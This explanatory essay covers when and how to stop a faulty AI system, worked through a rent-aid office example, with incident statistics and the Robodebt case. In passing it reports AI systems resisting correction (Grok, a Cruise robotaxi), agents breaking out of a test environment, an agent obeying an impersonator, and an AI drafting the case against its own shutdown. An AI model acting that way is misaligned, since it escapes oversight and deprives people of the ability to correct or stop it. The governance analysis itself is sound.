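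When a danger is severe and hard to measure, the trigger can be a failure to rule it out. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. It continued developing the model but paused internal activities with it that did not meet stricter security controls. This kind of rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It would be too strict for the rent-aid office, which can never rule out a wrong refusal.

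The office could also let permission to use the system expire. Perez discusses proposals for AI processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. Similarly, the system could lose its power to refuse applications on its own unless an audit every three months confirmed that it still worked. If the office missed an audit, staff should check the system's refusals rather than shut it down, so that a scheduling mistake doesn't delay applicants.

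### Who may stop the system

Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator. This works because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe, but some people press such buttons for fun. According to Perez, one British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Current British trains limit the damage by having the alarm apply the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides where the train can stop safely.

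In a refinery, the person who sees a leak may not know how to shut the plant down safely. US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, and a worker who notices danger has only the right to refuse work that could cause death or serious injury. California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. The refinery rule published by the California Department of Industrial Relations gives every employee, including contractors' staff, the right to recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit. The operator can order a shutdown without asking a manager.

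The employer must document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown. It must also let workers report hazards anonymously, and it must answer written reports within 30 days. Documentation makes a warning harder to ignore, since anyone investigating an accident can see who gave it and when. However, the rule sets no deadline for answering a recommendation to shut down. It also makes the refinery manager, who may have production targets to meet, responsible for compliance with the whole rule.

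The rules on worker participation are in dispute. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026), an oil industry association sued over the standard in 2019, arguing among other things that it was unclear and not reasonably necessary. In a 2024 settlement, the state agreed to propose changes under which employers would meet their duty to involve workers in safety reviews by giving notice of the reviews and considering what participants said. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists a public hearing on the revision in January 2026 but no effective date. The United Steelworkers union sponsored SB 966, a bill to write the existing participation and stop-work rules into statute. The committee's analysis contains no figures on how often workers have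 recommended a shutdown or whether the rule has prevented accidents, so the case for the rule rests on the reasoning behind it.

Managers can take the wider costs of a stop into account, but they take longer to reach and may have more to lose from it. An organisation can combine all three levels:

| | Anyone on the staff | Trained person on duty | Senior decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits a stop that | is safe and easy to reverse | has to happen quickly or in a fixed order | is long or affects many people |
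| Main risk | Needless stops | Sees only part of the consequences | Delay, or an interest in carrying on |
| At the rent-aid office | Holds a single refusal letter, and recommends a wider stop | Holds all refusals or payments for up to three working days | Orders a full or longer stop, and approves the restart |

Three days of checking all refusals cost €9,000 and, if the fault is real, prevent about €76,000 of excess harm. Giving the duty officer this power is therefore worthwhile even if seven out of eight such stops turn out to be needless. The plan should state this, because an officer who expects blame for a false alarm will wait for certainty. A restart should need more approval than a stop. Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety rules AI companies publish specify a named role only for expanding a model's use.

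People outside the organisation also need a way to report problems. Under the catalog by Poretschkin and colleagues, developers document how users and affected persons can complain, who evaluates the complaints, and to what extent a complaint can force a shutdown. The office could agree that if the tenants' advice centre reports five well-documented wrong refusals in a week, the duty officer must hold all refusals or explain in writing why not.

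### Keeping the decision away from those who lose by it

The rent-aid office earns nothing from its system, but it has a financial interest in keeping it running, because aid it wrongly refuses stays in the city's budget. A provider that charges per decision loses fees during a full stop and may face claims if the fault is real. Both have useful information about costs and repair times, but neither should decide whether to stop the system. The head of the office's legal department could decide instead, since that person has no savings or caseload target to meet.

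Someone far from the service may also stop it too readily, because they won't have to deal with the queue. The legal head should therefore hear from one person who speaks for the refused households and another who speaks for those who would have to wait.

The California refinery rule has a useful procedure for handling recommendations from the teams that analyse hazards and investigate accidents. The employer can reject a recommendation only by showing in writing that it rests on factual errors, is irrelevant to process safety or is infeasible, and cost alone does not make it infeasible. Team members can comment on the rejection, and the employer has to record their written comments and its final decision. The office could not adopt the restriction on cost, because it should not stop the system when doing so would leave applicants worse off than letting it run. It could adopt the rest, so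 that anyone who overrules a recommendation has to give a reason that its author can answer.

Staff also need protection. Perez notes that California and Connecticut forbid developers of frontier models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Those laws don't protect a caseworker who holds back 460 refusals because of a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, so the office has to promise protection in the plan.

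### When the provider holds the switch

Many deployers use a model that runs on the provider's servers, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, divides the response to a security incident between deployer and provider. The deployer contains compromised connections, disables the affected applications and coordinates with the provider. The provider can revoke access, pause training, restrict what the model can do or return to an earlier version known to be safe.

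A deployer should have at least one stop that works without the provider's help. The rent-aid office can hold refusals in its own case files. If the provider also sent the letters, the office would need an arrangement with the print shop or the postal service. For everything else it depends on the contract. O'Brien and colleagues advise AI companies to establish in their contracts that they may restrict a model after release. A deployer needs terms that work in the other direction as well:

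- a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, and a time limit for carrying out a stop
- a ban on changing or retraining the model after a suspected fault until both sides have a copy
- access to the records needed to investigate it
- as much notice as safety allows if the provider intends to withdraw the model
- no fees for decisions that the system does not make

A small deployer may not get these terms from a large provider. In that case, the deployer should record that the provider's stop may be slow or unavailable, and rely on its own stop instead.

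The provider also has to know that an order to stop is genuine. Perez mentions an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. The plan should name the people who can give the order and require the provider to call them back on a number agreed beforehand. The agent should have no part in deciding whether an order is valid.

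### Evidence to preserve

The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control, but Perez found no instrument in force that fully specifies what must be preserved when a system stops. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its operating data. For the rent-aid office, a complete set would include:

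- the version of the model, its settings and its instructions
- the applications it decided, with its decisions and any corrections by staff
- warnings and complaints, with the times at which people received them
- the order to stop, with the time it took effect and the tasks still open

Someone other than the provider should hold a copy, since the provider has a stake in which explanation is accepted. The first report should keep observations, such as "Caseworkers overturned 42 refusals", apart from guesses, such as "the new income rule caused it". A guess may steer the investigation if people repeat it often enough. The copies contain details of people's debts and families, so the office should restrict access and delete them once the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

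Copying should not delay an urgent stop. If a program is losing millions a minute, its operator should disconnect it before copying anything, preferably in a way that leaves the logs intact. The rent-aid office does not have to choose, because holding the letters prevents the harm and leaves the system intact for copying.

### When the system may come back

The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 set no date for its return. According to Perez, the US aviation authority lifted the order in November 2020, after issuing a directive that listed the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. The return required new software, new pilot training and a review by the regulator, but did not have to wait for the accident investigations to finish. The authority had used the same approach in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 until airlines had modified the battery system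 by an approved method.

Requiring proof of a repair before a restart is safer than setting a date, because the date can come before the repair is finished. It is also safer than relying on an assurance that the cause is understood, because people can understand a fault without having fixed it. But nobody knows in advance how long the stop will last. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, and an office whose queue becomes intolerable after seven weeks could not accept a stop that long without a better fallback.

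Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 returned much sooner, in stages, after the government had validated the company's new filter. No law set out any of these steps. The condition was narrow, since a filter that blocks one demonstrated method may not block the next. Restoring access in stages partly makes up for this, because a remaining weakness can be found while fewer people are exposed.

Perez found no AI rule that specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence, and proposes that an emergency order should list the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. Such an order would also lapse unless the authority renewed it, whereas the 737 MAX order stayed in force until someone proved the repair. Automatic expiry suits a stop ordered quickly on thin evidence, while a stop that follows a proper review can last until the repair is proven. The duty officer's hold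 at the rent-aid office therefore ends after three working days unless the legal head confirms it. Once confirmed, it lasts until the system meets the restart condition.

The office can set that condition in three stages:

1. The repaired system decides 300 old applications from households known to be eligible, half of them from the affected group. It passes if it wrongly refuses no more than nine in each half.
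2. It returns to live work, but caseworkers still check every refusal for two weeks. It passes if they overturn no more than 15 in either week.
3. It refuses applications on its own again, and the weekly sample of 100 resumes with its trigger of six.

A system as accurate as the caseworkers would fail the first stage about 3 times in 100. The faulty system would almost certainly fail, because it would wrongly refuse about 45 of the 150 households from the affected group. But a system that still made twice as many mistakes as the caseworkers would pass in each half more often than not, so the office should not skip the second stage to save €30,000 of overtime.

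### The completed record

The record below combines these decisions with the earlier estimates. The office signs it on the Monday after the audit, before the first refusal letters of the week go out.

| Entry | Rent-aid office |
|---|---|
| Situation | The system appears to refuse 60 of 600 eligible households a week, most of them from one group. Caseworkers would refuse 18. The repair will probably take four weeks, possibly two or eight. |
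| Evidence and its uncertainty | One audit. The auditors may have misjudged cases or drawn an unusual sample. The office puts the probability of the fault at about 0.6. This is a judgement, not a measurement. |
| Options | Full stop; staff check of every refusal; no change. The office rejected a cap on the number of applications and the removal of one group from the system. |
| Cost of stopping, over four weeks | Full stop: €120,000 for the city and €270,000 for waiting households, plus about €108,000 if the backlog takes another week to clear. Staff checks: €60,000 for the city. |
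| Harm from not stopping, over four weeks | If the fault is real: €504,000, with 168 more households wrongly refused than under caseworkers, about 17 of which lose their homes. At a probability of 0.6: €302,000. The figures leave out the wrong of discrimination. |
| Decision and reason | Staff check of every refusal. It is worthwhile above a probability of 0.12 and is the cheapest option for every likely repair time. If the audit is right, unchecked refusals are probably unlawful. |
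| Dissent | The senior caseworker wanted a full stop for one week, because tired colleagues may simply agree with the system. In response, the office hides the system's decision in 100 of the checks each week and compares the results. |
| Priority | Rank 3 of 4. The stop takes effect within one working day. |
| Who acts, and how | The head of the legal department gives the order. The duty officer, or a named deputy, sets all refusals to "held" and confirms with the print shop that none are waiting. The provider copies the model before it changes anything. The duty officer tells the housing department that a missing decision is not a refusal. |
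| Fallback | Caseworkers check 460 refusals a week. If they fall behind, refusals wait, and households with an eviction date come first. |
| What would change the decision | No more than 15 overturned refusals in each of two weeks: the audit was probably wrong, and the checks end. Signs that approvals are faulty too: the office compares the options again. |
| Restart condition | The three stages above. The head of the legal department approves each one. |
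| Review date | After two weeks, then every week. If the system has not passed the first stage after eight weeks, the office decides whether to retire it. |
| Not covered | Households refused before the audit. A separate team reopens their cases. |

The record is about two pages long. The calculations belong in an appendix, because someone who has to act within an hour needs only the rows on priority, who acts and the fallback.

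### Faults a reviewer should look for

A reviewer who did not help to write the record should check it for these faults:

- Someone wrote it afterwards. Its date is later than the stop, or it cites facts that nobody knew at the time. Later knowledge belongs in a dated addition.
- It considers only one option, or compares a full stop with no change and leaves out everything between them.
- It lists the organisation's costs in detail and covers the people affected in a sentence. At the rent-aid office, this would make no change look free.
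- It assumes in one cost estimate that customers can easily switch to something else, and in the other that they cannot.
- The trigger is a phrase such as "significant harm", which two people could apply differently to the same facts.
- The person named cannot carry out the stop, because they lack the password, work only on weekdays or left last year.
- The restart condition is "when the problem is solved", with no test and nobody to certify the result.
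- It records no dissent although people disagreed.
- An AI system drafted the case against its own shutdown, and nobody checked its claims against the organisation's own records.

The reviewer will not find all of these by reading the plan alone. They can also pick one scenario, phone the named deputy outside office hours and ask what the deputy would do first.

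## Why available stops often go unused

The rent-aid office's plan names the people who can stop the system and the signals they should act on. The plan helps only if those people act, and the public record of AI incidents suggests that often no one in their position does.

### What the incident record shows

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. It contains reports of AI systems that allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements with a procedure fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases personally.

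In 187 incidents the AI system had only an incidental part in the harm, and Perez excluded them. That left 1,213:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private organisation, usually by withdrawing the system | 76 |
| A government or agency order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider that cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

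Nothing stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and an automatic switch was the least common way of stopping one. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete does not count as a stop, though the two are hard to tell apart. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one running into a small child.

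For each of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system. In 340, a stop was available, meaning that someone could have pressed a switch or used a legal power, but nobody did. A stop was possible in the other 632, but in 506 of them nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, and in 126 nobody had built the necessary technology. The pattern is reversed for physical harms, where the technology was missing in 80 per cent of cases. The 506 also include many deepfakes and similar content, which Perez classed as legal gaps by convention. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is the lack of a reliable filter would class many of them as technical gaps instead.

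Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle, and only two in which the system resisted. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Resistance therefore explains very few of the unused stops in this record, although the record ends before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

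The count of 340 available stops that nobody used is the most important figure here, but also among the least certain. The two models agreed on whether the AI system was central to the harm in 91 per cent of incidents, on what stopped it in 80 per cent, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the three questions it was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, though it tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five.

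The database is also biased because it collects things that went wrong. If an engineer notices a fault and switches the system off before anyone gets hurt, there is usually nothing to report. The true share of faulty systems that somebody stops may therefore be much higher than 20 per cent. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be recorded than less visible ones such as a wrongly refused benefit.

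The study does not assess whether each stop would have prevented more harm than it caused, so 80 per cent is not a rate of wrong decisions. The 972 would include both an office that kept its system running through an eight-week repair because the queue would do more harm than the errors, and an office that ignored its audit. The other 20 per cent is not a rate of right decisions either, since a system stopped years too late counts as stopped.

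### Rules and buttons that people do not use

Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the aircraft is not stable by a certain height, for example because it is too fast or too high. They then climb and try again, which is called a go-around. About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and pilots continue with about 388 of those.

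The pilots are trained professionals with a written rule for when to abandon a landing, undisputed authority to do so, and their own lives at stake. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013) looked to the pilots' psychology in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* to explain why they land anyway. One likely reason is that accidents are rare, so nearly all of the 388 approaches end in a safe landing, and each safe landing makes the rule look less necessary to them.

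The rule may be too strict, and pilots may often be right to ignore it, although the foundation calls the failure to go around the biggest risk factor in approach and landing accidents. Even if the rule is right, it gives little protection when pilots break it 97 per cent of the time. Either someone has to find out why they break it, or the threshold has to move to a point where they will act.

An accident near Boston shows that even a simple stop can go unused. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, and two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. Perez, who describes the case, also cites research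 that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so passers-by are usually more helpful than this. Even the riders who tried to help did not use the button. A caseworker who has never put a refusal on hold may likewise argue with the software or write to a colleague before thinking of the hold.

### Warnings that look routine

People can also respond to a warning but misunderstand it. On 15 November 2014, workers at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, were trying to clear a blocked pipe. Their plan had no safety review or written procedures. When methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, began to flow through the piping, high-pressure alarms appeared on the control consoles, according to Safety News Alert.

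Two workers in another part of the plant thought the pressure was a routine problem unrelated to the blocked pipe. They opened valves to drain the line, and the liquid ran into a poorly ventilated building and turned into gas. One of them made a distress call. Both died, as did two colleagues who came to help, according to EHS Today's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*. Nearly 24,000 pounds of the chemical escaped. AIHA (2019) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, also found that a weak emergency response had made the release larger and longer. DuPont disputed parts of the board's earlier findings.

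At Knight Capital, staff did not read the 97 e-mails that pointed to the fault. At La Porte, the alarms worked and people acted on the pressure, but they wrongly attributed it to a familiar cause. If anyone had connected the alarms with the work on the blocked pipe, they could have stopped that work and kept people out of the building.

The rent-aid office could make the same mistake. If appeals rise in January, a manager may attribute the increase to heating bills, as in other years. A fixed threshold for the number of appeals helps because nobody has to interpret the increase before acting.

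### When a stop becomes too expensive

An organisation may also leave a stop unused because it could no longer bear the consequences of using it. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* describes how good engineering contributes to this. Software engineers try to remove single points of failure, and they plan for someone cutting the power to some of the machines. A system that survives such accidents is also harder to switch off on purpose.

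People often come to depend on an AI system before anyone knows about the danger. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can discover ways of making a model more capable long after its release. By then, other companies may have built the model into many products.

Suppose that the rent-aid office's caseworkers could decide all 1,000 applications a week when it introduced the system, and that it then stopped replacing those who left. Each year the remaining staff can decide 150 fewer. The fault, the repair time of four weeks and the overtime of €30,000 a week stay the same:

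| Years since the system began | Applications staff can decide per week | Cost of a four-week full stop | Probability of a fault above which the stop pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | €120,000 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 850 | €255,000 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 700 | €390,000 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 550 | €525,000 | never pays |

After three years, a full stop costs more than the €504,000 of harm it would prevent, even if the fault is certain. A manager who then refuses to stop the system has calculated correctly. The mistake was to let the staff shrink without counting how much that raised the cost of a stop. After another year, caseworkers could decide only 400 applications a week, too few to check all 460 refusals, so the office would also lose its cheapest option. It can prevent this by maintaining a fallback from the start.

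There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. The essay argues for it without measurements, and the figures in the table are invented. The essay predicts that emotional dependence will create perhaps as much resistance to shutdowns as economic dependence. The protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o fit that prediction.

### Savings for the operator, harm for everyone else

If the rent-aid office leaves its system unchanged, the city pays nothing and the applicants bear the whole €504,000. Decision-makers who don't bear the losses have a reason to doubt every warning. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an extreme example. It was a simple automated calculation with no machine learning, but the AI Incident Database includes it because it made decisions about people as an AI system might.

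The scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A program compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to go online and explain the difference. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. The agency could add a 10 per cent penalty.

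The law, however, based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The program would divide the year's A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculate a debt that the person did not owe.

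The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. The new plan covered more than 866,000 cases from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. In September 2016 the agency began sending 20,000 letters a week.

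A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later established what officials had known. The overview chapter of its report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes one warning after another:

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging is lawful | Ministers learn in February 2015 that the law would have to change, but the proposal that goes to Cabinet leaves out averaging and says no new law is necessary |
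| 2015 | In trials, only about 40 per cent of people make contact | The government introduces the scheme without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | The press reports wrong debts and a suicide, and the national council of welfare organisations writes to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics in the media |
| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone proves nothing | The agency corrects those cases, does not appeal, and carries on |
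| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | Nobody has the advice completed or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers say that averaging cannot prove the debt in a court case | The agency recalculates that debt to zero, and seeks advice from the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | In November the government stops raising debts in this way |

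The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. By 27 January of that year, the online version had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people. The scheme eventually raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, according to the University of Sydney (2023). The two counts may not cover quite the same cases, but most of the 526,000 people probably received their debts after the time when the commission thought the government should have acted.

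The agency did pause the scheme in January 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but it used the pause to fix problems recipients had had with the new system and left the averaging in place. Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, was investigating. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme met the legal requirements, and the scheme resumed. That finding relied on what the Department of Social Services had told the Ombudsman. The department had first supplied only a new opinion in favour of averaging. When pressed, it handed over the 2014 advice but falsely explained that the agency had since changed its plans. So the agency had used the stop, but the test for restarting the system did not cover its main fault, and the evidence came from people with an interest in the result.

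The anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison failed to make sure Cabinet was properly informed. Officials who knew only the Ombudsman's report had some reason to think the scheme was lawful, which is one way a false assurance can keep a system running.

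The case for stopping Robodebt in early 2017 was clear. No one was waiting for its output, and staff could have gone back to reviewing files by hand. The government would have given up some repayments, but it had no right to collect debts when its only evidence was averaged income.

The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme lost the government A$565 million, because it cost A$971 million to run and wind up and saved only A$406 million. The prime minister gave these figures at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's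 largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the total cost above A$2.4 billion, but that appears to be the written-off debts plus two legal settlements, so it is not comparable with the net loss.

None of these sums includes the harm to recipients. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. It also described people who had to find payslips up to five years old, although the agency's website had told people to keep them for six months.

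Several of its 57 recommendations would make it harder to ignore a warning. One would require a department to have draft legal advice completed within three months of receiving it, or record why not. Others would give public servants a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and have the government consider a body that audits automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman.

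Perez counts Robodebt among the 41 systems that a court stopped, but the minister had announced the end of the practice eight days before the court set aside one woman's debt on 27 November 2019. The commission thought the scheme should have ended almost three years before the court's decision.

### Needless stops

An organisation that takes these concerns seriously may begin shutting systems down too readily. Nobody can tell from the incident database how often this happens, because it collects reports of harm caused by AI systems. If someone switches off a harmless system by mistake, the people who relied on it may suffer, but nobody would report that there.

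If pilots always followed their go-around rule, 10,000 approaches would lead to 400 go-arounds instead of 12. Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns that a go-around is "not without risk" and that the industry has to understand this risk before encouraging more of them. Stopping an escalator suddenly without cause can also injure riders.

The US government's order against Fable 5 is the most prominent AI stop that may have been needless, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was, because neither the order nor the evidence behind it has been published.

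False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. O'Brien and colleagues note that those who monitor an AI model may have more data than they can handle, and must keep both false alarms and missed dangers low. If the rent-aid office had set its trigger at three overturned refusals instead of six, a duty officer would needlessly hold up refusals about 17 times a year and would have reason to doubt the next alarm. With the trigger at six, more than half of the alarms would be real, so people would be more likely to act on them.

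The office can measure both needless stops and missed ones by keeping a log. After every stop, someone records whether the fault was real. When a trigger is met and nobody acts, someone records why and what happened next. If most stops prove needless, the office can raise the threshold for stopping. If staff keep failing to act on a trigger that proves right, the office can leave the trigger as it is but has to find out what is holding them back.
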